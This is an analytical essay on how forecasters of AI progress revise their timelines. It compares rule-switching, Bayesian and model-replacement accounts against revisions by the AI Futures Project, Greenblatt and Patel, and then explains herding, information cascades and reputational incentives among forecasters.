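This is the switching formula with m = 1 and b = 1 ÷ (2s²). A b of 2 corresponds to typical errors of half a doubling. If a Bayesian starts by giving the two rules equal weight, the only difference from the worked example is that old results never fade.

The formula also gives a good reason to respond less when results are erratic, because larger typical errors mean a larger s and so a smaller b. This may partly explain what happened in the high-cost markets. Forgetting old results can also be reasonable, because a Bayesian who thinks the pace of AI progress sometimes changes permanently should give less weight to results from before a possible change.

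Under Ba's theory of replacing one model with another, people move much less at first. Suppose a person starts with the naive rule and switches once the evidence favours the trend rule by a factor of 20. In the worked example, this factor is 7.4 after the reading of 2, falls to 2.2 after the reading of 2.2, and returns to 7.4 after the reading of 3.8. It stays below 20, so the person keeps the naive rule throughout. If the next reading is 5, the factor rises to about 96 and the person switches completely.

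| New reading | Switching model: share using trend rule | Bayesian: weight on trend rule | Ba's forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% | Naive rule |
| 2.2 | 45% | 69% | Naive rule |
| 3.8 | 75% | 88% | Naive rule |
| 5 | 96% | 99% | Trend rule |

Between switches, Ba's forecaster may still move a date by a year or two when revising their estimate of a trend's speed. Returning to an abandoned theory is as hard as leaving it, because the old theory must explain all the data 20 times better than its replacement. If the evidence favours the trend rule by a factor of 20, it must shift 400-fold before the forecaster returns to the naive rule.

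People can hold a wrong theory indefinitely if it leads them to avoid the evidence against it. In one of Ba's examples, investors who are extremely pessimistic about shares stay out of the market and never learn that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and find out. Someone who thinks AI models are useless may likewise never try one, though published test results could still change their mind. Ba also finds that if there is no limit on the number of rival theories people consider, they may abandon even the true theory for one that happens to fit past data better.

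The three accounts differ most after a long run of accurate forecasts. Suppose the time horizon doubles exactly once in each of ten scored periods and then doesn't grow at all in the eleventh. With the settings from the worked example, the trend rule's share in the switching model falls from 98% to 50%, because the older successes now carry little weight. The Bayesian still gives the trend rule a probability above 99.99%. Ba's forecaster would have adopted the trend rule after two periods and still keeps it after the eleventh.

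The difference would not show immediately, because after a period without growth the trend rule also forecasts no growth. Suppose the horizon then resumes growing by one doubling per period. Both rules' forecasts are wrong by the same amount, so the share of people using each rule doesn't change. The average person in the switching model now expects half a doubling in the next period, while the Bayesian and Ba's forecaster expect a full one.

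The accounts are harder to distinguish using a group's average. If Ba's forecasters require different amounts of evidence, some will adopt the trend rule early and others late, and the average will rise gradually, much as it would for Bayesians. A mixed result such as the reading of 2.2 would help distinguish them. Under the switching model, many people would abandon the trend rule after such a result, while Bayesians would put somewhat less weight on it. Ba's forecasters who had already adopted the rule would keep it.

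Individual forecasts would also distinguish switching from Bayesian weighting. After a surprise, Bayesians with similar starting beliefs should all revise their forecasts by a similar, moderate amount, whereas if people are switching rules, some should revise a lot and others barely at all.

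## Where the switching model fits AI forecasters and where it fails

Testing the switching model on real people requires forecasters who publish their reasons as well as their dates. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has published both since April 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have also explained large changes of mind.

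In the switching model, forecasters revise their dates by re-estimating a trend or by switching to a rule that has recently been more accurate. The model does not cover forecasters who find a mistake in their own calculations, decide that a milestone requires less ability than they had thought, or learn something that none of their rules used.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The project has changed its milestones as well as its dates. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. An automated coder is a somewhat easier milestone, reached when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without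 AI.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early to mid 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

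In April 2025 the group's model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its replacement, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later. The main reason was that the group corrected downward its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The December post attributes more of the shift to such modelling changes than to new evidence. The time horizons METR measures had grown unusually fast that year, so forecasters who only re-estimated the trend would have moved their dates earlier.

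The April 2026 revision fits the switching model much better. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that three new models had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Part of the cut reflects a change in the measure, because the trend was steeper on METR's enlarged test.

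Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By a rough calculation, the faster trend accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in his timeline, and the lower threshold accounts for the rest. The best 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Getting from 1.5 hours to three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year shortens that by another 6 months. The group's full model gives earlier dates because it lets growth accelerate, but Lifland's revision also supports the conclusion that the faster trend mattered more, since his date moved about as far as Kokotajlo's and the update lists no change to his threshold.

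In August the dates moved earlier again, by about six to eight months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this as a small change. It is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty, since Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The forecasters had added two methods to the time-horizon trend, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

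The programming method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI (2 − 1 = 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers being 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would make the date six months earlier. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

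The August forecasts are also more clearly conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of the group had already been assuming this, but their earlier documents implied the opposite. Any forecaster who dropped an allowance for slowdowns would have got an earlier date without changing their mind about the technology.

### The November surprise

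On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central estimate that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

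Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They named METR's report as the largest single reason. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive.

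In December 2025 the group moved its dates later, largely because it expected less of this kind of speed-up. If METR is right, that revision made the forecast worse.

METR's estimate is very uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.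 Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much Kokotajlo would have to trust METR to revise fully. Suppose he started with a 4% chance that the speed-up was at least 1.7. If METR was ten times as likely to publish these figures when the speed-up was that large as when it was smaller, his odds would rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of 29%. To reach 50%, METR would have to be 24 times as likely to publish them, which is hard to justify for an estimate with such a wide range.

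A larger revision is reasonable for someone who also thinks the model that produced the 4% was wrong, as the group did. It looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. It also reran the old model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule within one model, but it treats METR's uncertain estimate as a fact. When the group also required a speed-up factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

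The group also based its new date on an extrapolation of the recent pace of progress, which gave the second half of 2027 even without further acceleration. That part of the revision is an ordinary use of the trend rule.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks some forecasters reacted too much to METR's report, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But Mowshowitz also argues, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that many of these revisions were overdue. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Both criticisms can be right, because people who discounted Anthropic's statements in September may have revised their forecasts too little then and too much in November.

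### Greenblatt's reversal

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. Greenblatt lowered that to about 15% in August, and the chance by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

Progress in 2025 was faster than the long-run trend. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. But Greenblatt had thought a much larger jump was plausible, to horizons of eight hours by that summer. When that didn't happen, very fast progress seemed less likely, and Greenblatt moved the forecast later.

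Greenblatt also discounted the latest trend, because the faster growth could have been a single jump when o3 came out. Greenblatt expected doublings every 170 days, which put reliable month-long tasks about four years away, compared with a little over three years at the 2025 pace.

This revision comes closest to what the switching model describes, since a prediction of very fast progress failed and lost support. But Greenblatt moved by ten percentage points and kept some belief in the fast scenario, as a Bayesian who gives weight to several theories would.

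By March 2026, Greenblatt had almost doubled the probability again, to just under 30% by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives several reasons, including that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both done better than Greenblatt expected. One such surprise would not have mattered much, but Opus 4.6 then beat expectations too. In the switching model, a run of errors in the same direction should lead people to change their forecasts.

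Greenblatt's other reasons could not have come from scores on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had set AI to work on two very large software projects, where a model can easily test its own results and keep correcting them, and judged that it did three to twelve months' worth of useful work on them with little help. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, but now thought they were about 20 times as long, and called the earlier figure an error.

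Greenblatt's move from 25% to 15% and then to almost 30% within fifteen months may be over-reaction, but two changes by one person are too few to tell. Greenblatt describes the numbers as unstable on reflection. In the week before publication, the forecast timelines had also moved noticeably later after more thought, with no major new result.

### Patel's new argument

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away.

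Patel gives three reasons: debates with other people, AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, and METR's report. The second is partly a trend, but Patel uses it to argue that AI research is also open to this kind of progress, rather than to extrapolate from mathematics scores to superintelligence. Patel argues that AI could therefore soon match the best human researchers, and that automating research would then fit a great deal of progress into a single year.

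In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still makes the earlier case for late dates, arguing that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. Finding another route to superintelligence led Patel to revise the forecast. The switching model does not describe this change, because Patel added a rule and people in the model only move among existing ones.

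### Sorting the reasons

| Revision | Reasons that fit the model | Reasons that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 (later) | Very fast progress failed to appear; trend re-estimated | Reassessed how far month-long tasks are from full automation |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (later) | | Corrected how the model treats AI's effect on research |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 (earlier) | Several models in a row beat expectations | New demonstrations; a misjudged gap between kinds of task |
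| AI Futures Project, April 2026 (earlier) | Trend re-estimated with new models | Kokotajlo's lower threshold; METR's revised test |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 (slightly earlier) | Faster pace compared with *AI 2027* | Two new methods; a clearer condition |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (earlier) | Recent pace extrapolated | METR's estimate of AI's own contribution |
| Patel, November 2026 (earlier) | Progress on checkable problems | A new argument about automating research; METR's report |

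The middle column overstates the model's success. Someone who has used only the trend rule for years would also re-estimate the trend after new results, so most of these entries are not evidence of switching. Evidence of switching would be a forecaster giving up one method because another has predicted recent results better, and none of the seven revisions clearly shows this.

These are the reasons people gave in public, and they may have had others. A forecaster might drop a method after it fails and then describe the change as a modelling improvement. Published reasons cannot rule that out, but it is unlikely for the December 2025 change, because recent results supported a change in the opposite direction.

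### Why distant forecasts have no score

Within a year, forecasters can check a rule that predicts next year's time horizon, but they can't yet check one that predicts an automated coder in 2030. Until the outcome is known, they may judge an old forecast by a newer one. In April 2025, the group's model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland suspected that the model had unknown flaws and published 2030 instead. In December 2025, after the new model gave later dates, he wrote that 2030 looked "more right". He again set his own date later than the model's, at mid 2032 rather than late 2030. He repeated the argument in August 2026.

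So Lifland did favor a rule because of its record, which was to add time for unknown mistakes. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was judging the rule by whether it agreed with his group's next model. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a company could hardly rely on such a researcher unless AI could also do its coding. Judged by that forecast, December 2028 had been the better date, and adding time had made the forecast worse. The rule's record had reversed within three months, although there was still no superhuman coder to test it against.

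The group also checks its scenario against events, which does produce a real score. In the summer, it estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, a pace that would bring the automated coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier to account for this. He kept one forecast and adjusted its timing to match the observed pace, which resembles Pei's account, in which people keep a rule and adjust it, more than it resembles switching.

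Even short-range scores depend on what forecasters choose to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. In that data, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicts. A trend rule could therefore score well on METR's tasks and badly on everyday work in the same months, and the switching formula doesn't determine which score should count.

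### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 curves

A good short-range score is also weak evidence for a curve if very different curves would have scored as well. The blogger titotal, who found the error in the LEAP survey, made a related criticism of the April 2025 model after studying its code.

The forecasters had given roughly 40% weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third 3.65. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the curve passes every possible horizon by then, wherever it starts. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

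METR's recent measurements are too noisy to reliably distinguish this curve from ordinary exponential growth. Three doublings take 12.2 months on the accelerating curve and 13.5 on the ordinary one, where every doubling takes 4.5 months. But Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder was a horizon of ten years, or about 20,000 hours of work. Reaching it from 15 minutes takes about 37 months on the accelerating curve and 73 on the ordinary one, before allowing for AI's effect on research. Forecasters using different curves could therefore have equally good records and still disagree by three years about when a superhuman coder will arrive.

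titotal also objected that the forecasters had given no uncertainty to the 10% figure, and that one of their arguments for acceleration pointed the other way. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. This makes recent progress look faster than it was, because the older models had been finished long before anyone outside could test them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they would drop that argument and fix several other errors, and they paid titotal $500 for finding them. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, and Lifland accepted that having so many adjustable assumptions was a reason to distrust the forecast. But they defended including acceleration, arguing that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the doublings must get easier at some point. They couldn't get data for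 some important factors, but thought that leaving those out would make the forecast worse. They still considered the model the best available and superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

Their argument gives a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it does not establish when it will start or how strong it will be, and the date depends on both. Later evidence has partly supported their argument. Greenblatt concluded in 2026 that horizons on large, easily checked software tasks were already growing faster than exponentially. METR also found acceleration, but attributed most of it to AI helping with research, which the 2025 model treated separately. titotal's point about the data still holds, because nobody could have inferred the 10% figure from the measurements available in April 2025.

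### Combining methods instead of choosing one

The AI Futures Project's members use several rules at once. In August, each member weighted the time-horizon, programming and revenue methods, and the model mixed the three forecasts using those weights.

Such weights could follow the switching formula, with one person's weights replacing a group's shares. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does not base them on past accuracy. It gives the most weight to the programming method because the speed-up from an automated coder is easier to estimate than the matching time horizon or revenue. The authors aren't sure that any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They also override trends they expect to fail. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they assumed a current rate of only five to seven times a year because they expected growth to slow.

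After mixing the methods, each author adjusted the result. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. In December 2025, by contrast, Kokotajlo had mostly set aside his strong sense that an automated coder was less than five years off and trusted the model.

Combining methods is sensible when nobody knows which is best, since their errors may partly cancel. This works less well if the methods share assumptions. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have unconsciously favoured ones that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple programming calculation before he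 set his inputs. Three months later, all of them moved to 2027.

### When AI changes the trend it is predicting

In the laboratory experiments, the rule that turned the average forecast into a price stayed the same throughout a session. But in AI development, a capable enough AI changes the process that produces the next one. A trend rule could therefore predict very well until that change and then fail when the forecast matters most.

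Suppose one forecaster expects progress to continue at a constant pace. Another expects AI to add 2% to that pace now, and expects the addition to double every five months. After ten months, the second forecaster predicts only 4% more total progress than the first. Noise could easily hide that difference, so the first ten months of data would barely help anyone choose between the two forecasts. After thirty months, the second forecaster predicts a pace 2.3 times the first's.

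The AI Futures Project's November figures suggest that something like this has happened. The project used estimates that AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November, so the extra speed more than tripled in six months. Even Greenblatt, who follows this closely, had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up in 2026.

Re-estimating the trend captures the new pace but still assumes that the pace will not change again. Economists could add a third rule to the switching model, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. This rule would start with almost no track record, so few forecasters would adopt it until the acceleration was well under way. The AI Futures Project included this feedback in its model from the start because its members thought it followed from how AI companies do research. They were wrong about its size, and in December 2025 they revised it in what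 now looks like the wrong direction, but they considered it without first seeing it in the data.

Adding rules also makes the model harder to test. If economists can add a rule after every surprise, the model will fit any past results without predicting new ones. To test it, they would have to fix the list of rules in advance and score each rule on results that were not used to develop it.

Testing the switching model requires scoring the curves that forecasters might use, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does this. It fits several curves, including a straight line and one that accelerates, to four measures of AI ability, and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including METR's 50% time horizon, show strong evidence of acceleration. The test would also require records of which curve each forecaster was using at each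 date, to show whether they moved towards the curves that had predicted best.

The weights from August 2026 could supply part of that record. The AI Futures Project's three methods imply near-term values for time horizons, programmers' speed and revenue, and the group plans to keep updating its forecasts. Researchers could check whether its members later give more weight to the method with the smallest recent error. They would first have to put errors in hours, speed and dollars on a common scale, for example by calculating how many months early or late each method was.

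## What herding is and how it arises

In the switching model, forecasters respond only to results, but real forecasters also read one another. Kokotajlo, for example, deferred partly to Lifland and Greenblatt in his August 2026 forecast. Whether that counts as herding depends on how much weight their views deserved.

### What counts as herding

Forecasters herd when they state a forecast closer to the consensus than their information warrants. The consensus is the average or median of the forecasts they can already see. Their information includes public results, private knowledge, and what they can infer from other people's forecasts about the evidence those people hold, with each piece counted once.

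Suppose the consensus median date for AGI is 2040, and a forecaster has private evidence that would point to 2030 on its own. If that evidence is about as reliable as everything behind the consensus, the forecaster should say 2035. Moving that far toward the consensus is not herding, but going further and saying 2038 would be. Because honest forecasters also move toward the consensus, their forecasts bunch together. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) point out in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that forecasts can vary less than the outcomes even without herding.

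Forecasters may also move together because they share evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding". In their example, interest rates rise and many investors sell shares at once, each reacting to the rise without needing to know what the others did.

Argument can also make forecasts converge. If a colleague finds a mistake in a forecaster's spreadsheet, and the forecaster confirms and corrects it, their forecasts will probably end up closer. But the forecaster now has better information, and would have made the same correction if a stranger had pointed out the mistake.

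Deference means moving towards someone's forecast because of who holds it, without assessing their reasons. It is reasonable when that person probably knows more, as an employee of an AI company might about unreleased models, and when the size of the move matches how much more they know. Herding means giving the consensus more weight than the knowledge of the people who hold it justifies.

One way to separate these cases is to imagine that experts can see the data and arguments but not each other's forecasts. They would still revise in response to shared evidence or argument, but they could no longer defer or herd. Distinguishing reasonable deference from herding is harder, because it requires knowing how good the other experts' evidence is.

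Economists often use "herding" more broadly. For Bikhchandani and Sharma, investors herd whenever seeing other people's decisions makes them reverse their own. This includes cases where deferring to others is sensible, so herding in this sense is not necessarily a mistake.

### Information cascades

Two 1992 papers independently showed how sensible people can all end up making the same wrong choice. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, leaving only the 51% chance in A's favour, so the second person goes to A as well. The third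 person knows that the second would have chosen A with either tip, so that choice reveals nothing, and the third person is in the same position as the second. The same is true of everyone who follows, so all 100 people eat at A.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calls this an informational cascade and calculates how often it leads people to the wrong conclusion. To apply the model to AI, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive soon or late, and each forecaster has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The forecasters speak in turn, saying only "short timelines" or "long timelines". Each hears the earlier statements but not the clues behind them.

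Ann speaks first. Her clue suggests an early date, so she says "short". Bob can infer her clue from her answer. If his clue agrees, he says "short" too. If it suggests a late date, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Bob says "short". Carol knows that Ann's clue pointed to soon and that Bob's probably did. If AGI is coming soon, the chance of hearing "short" from both is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. If it is coming late, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. Hearing "short" from both therefore favours soon by about 3 to 1. If Carol's own clue points to late, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, but that is still a 57% chance that AGI is coming soon, so she says "short" too.

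Dan knows that Carol would have said "short" with either clue, so he learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same choice she did, so he also says "short", as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their clues must have differed and would cancel out, so Carol would rely on her own clue, as Ann did. Each pair of speakers therefore has a 59.5% chance of starting a correct cascade, a 19.5% chance of starting a wrong one and a 21% chance of starting neither. The chance that the group eventually ends in a wrong cascade is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. Someone using only their own clue would be wrong 30% of the time, so listening to any number of predecessors barely helps. If 100 forecasters revealed their clues, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 10,000.

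Carol's belief is reasonable, and "short" is the better of her two options. But someone whose clue agreed with Ann and Bob would be 88% confident and would also say "short", so Carol sounds as convinced as that person. Her statement is closer to the consensus than her 57% confidence warrants.

Because a cascade rests on little evidence, a little contrary evidence can end it. Suppose that after fifty people have said "short", everyone sees a result that points to late and is as reliable as one private clue. The odds that "short" is right fall from 3:1 to 1.3:1, so the next person whose own clue points to late will say "long". A community of AI forecasters in a cascade could agree for years and then reverse after one modest result.

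A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. If Ann's clue is right 71% of the time, Bob will always follow her instead of tossing a coin, and so will everyone else. The group is then wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call such people "fashion leaders" in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. They note that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following senior ones.

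### Why precise forecasts prevent cascades

Carol's clue is lost because she can give only one of two answers. If forecasters state probabilities instead, others can work out what her clue was. Ann says 70%. Bob says 84% if his clue agrees with Ann's and 50% if it doesn't. If Bob says 84%, Carol says 93% if her clue agrees with theirs and 70% if it doesn't, so Dan can tell from her number which clue she had. Every speaker adds information, so no cascade starts.

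Rounding can bring cascades back. In a case from the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people can choose only 0%, 50% or 100% and lose points in proportion to their squared error. Suppose Ann believes the probability is 70%. Her expected loss is 0.30 if she says 100% and 0.25 if she says 50%, so she says 50%. She would say the same if her clue pointed the other way. Her answer therefore reveals nothing, and everyone after her also says 50%. If people could also choose 25% or 75%, her answer would reveal her clue.

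The less each person knows, the finer the scale has to be for their choice to reveal it. If clues are right only 51% of the time, even 49 evenly spaced options aren't enough, because the option nearest to 51% is 50%. Similarly, if a forecaster's private evidence justifies moving a date by three months but they publish the same year as before, the forecast reveals none of that evidence.

AI forecasters who publish full probability curves do not create the conditions for this kind of cascade. But people often reduce those curves to "short timelines" or a single year, and listeners who hear only the short version can still start a cascade. People also learn less from watching coarse choices, such as whether someone changes careers because of AI, than from reading the forecasts.

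Allowing precise answers doesn't prevent herding if only the exact right answer earns a reward. In Banerjee's formal model, people can choose any point on a line, but only one earns a reward. Copying someone's exact choice is then better than choosing a point close to it, and a cascade can start. A prize for naming the exact day AGI arrives would create the same incentive.

Listeners also need to know what information a forecast is based on. Unless Dan knows that Bob had already heard Ann, he can't tell from Bob's 50% that Bob's clue pointed to "late", and it will look to him as if Bob received no clue.

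### Herding to protect a reputation

People in a cascade want to be right, but forecasters may also want to look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations can rationally copy other managers and ignore their own information.

In their model, some managers are capable and others aren't, and none of them knows which kind they are. Capable managers all see the same clue, while the others see random noise. Suppose half of all forecasters are capable, their shared clue is right 80% of the time, and the rest are right half the time. Two forecasters report in turn, and an employer who takes both reports at face value later sees the outcome. By Bayes' rule, the employer's probability that the second forecaster is capable becomes:

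| Second forecaster's report | If it was right | If it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong alone damages a forecaster's reputation by far the most. Two capable forecasters would have seen the same clue, so if two forecasters disagree, at least one must be incapable. If both make the same wrong forecast, they may both be capable but unlucky.

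Suppose the second forecaster's clue contradicts the first forecaster's report. The two outcomes are then equally likely, so agreeing with the first report gives an average reputation of about 56%, while disagreeing gives 33%. The second forecaster therefore agrees, and an employer who understands this incentive learns nothing from the second report.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this result required capable people to tend to be right or wrong together. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that it usually doesn't. Even when forecasters have independent clues, one who wants to look right will name whichever outcome now seems more likely. If everyone initially leaned slightly towards "soon" and the first forecaster said "soon", a second forecaster with an equally reliable clue pointing to "late" would still say "soon".

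In their 2006 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that concern for reputation can pull even a single forecaster towards what the public already believes. For example, a forecaster's private evidence might point to 2030 when the consensus is 2040, making 2035 the honest forecast. An audience that expects honesty would infer from a forecast of 2035 that the private evidence pointed to 2030. But the forecaster thinks 2035 is more likely to be close to the truth, and would look better informed if the audience believed the evidence pointed there. The forecaster can give that impression by publishing a date halfway between 2035 and 2040.

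This stops working once the audience expects it. In the resulting equilibrium, a forecaster who cares only about reputation can credibly reveal that their evidence points to an earlier date than the consensus, but not how much earlier. Concern for reputation therefore makes forecasts coarser, and cascades can form only when forecasts are coarse.

### Exaggerating to stand out

Competition can have the opposite effect. Suppose many forecasters enter a contest in which those closest to the outcome share a prize. An honest forecast has the best chance of winning, but many rivals will have chosen dates near the consensus, so a winner there would share the prize with more people. A forecaster who moves slightly away from the consensus loses little accuracy and would share the prize with fewer people.

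*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) gives a formula for how far forecasters should move from their honest estimates to win a contest. With very many contestants, the forecaster whose honest estimate is 2035 should put about 62% of the weight on private evidence instead of 50%, and say 2034. If forecasters care about both reputation and winning, the two incentives push their forecasts in opposite directions and cancel out only at one exact balance.

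The evidence from finance is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies in which analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus, and another whose results fit herding. Other studies they review found that less experienced analysts herd more, which makes sense if those analysts still have to earn a reputation.

### Incentives when the answer lies years away

These theories assume that somebody judges the forecast once the outcome is known. But someone who forecasts AGI for 2040 will apply for jobs, grants and promotions long before then. Marinovic and colleagues note that if nobody ever learned the outcome, a forecaster who cared only about reputation would repeat what the public already believed. An AGI forecaster is in nearly that position for many years. Their review also cites evidence that analysts herd more when forecasting further ahead, although analysts' horizons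 are probably much shorter than those of most AGI forecasts.

A distant prize for accuracy gives forecasters little reason to exaggerate. They have more reason to do so for attention, because a startling date can attract readers immediately. An accuracy contest also limits how much forecasters exaggerate, because those who move too far from their honest estimate are less likely to win. Forecasters seeking attention face no such limit if their audience rewards surprising forecasts and won't learn for years whether they were right.

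Forecasters' incentives depend on their audience. A junior researcher applying to an organisation whose staff expect AGI by 2030 may gain by agreeing with them, and an economist may gain by agreeing with colleagues who expect it in 2060. If both shade their forecasts this way, each group will look more united and further from the other. A newsletter writer may do better by disagreeing with everyone. Company leaders who need investment may prefer whichever date helps them raise money, even if it is far from the consensus. People who answer anonymous surveys have little reason to adjust their forecasts for an audience.

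People can check forecasts about next year sooner than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. These short-term forecasts would discourage herding on AGI dates only if people used them to decide whose dates to trust, but Epoch AI found that respondents with early and late AGI dates forecast the 2025 benchmark results about equally well.

### Counting one source several times

Forecasters can also herd by accident. Suppose an employee at an AI company tells three podcasters that AGI will probably arrive in 2030, and all three repeat it. A listener who expected 2040 hears all three podcasts. If the employee's evidence is as good as the listener's own, the listener should move to 2035. But if the listener treats the podcasters as three independent sources and averages all four dates, the result is mid-2032. The listener has moved too close to the consensus by counting one person's evidence three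 times.

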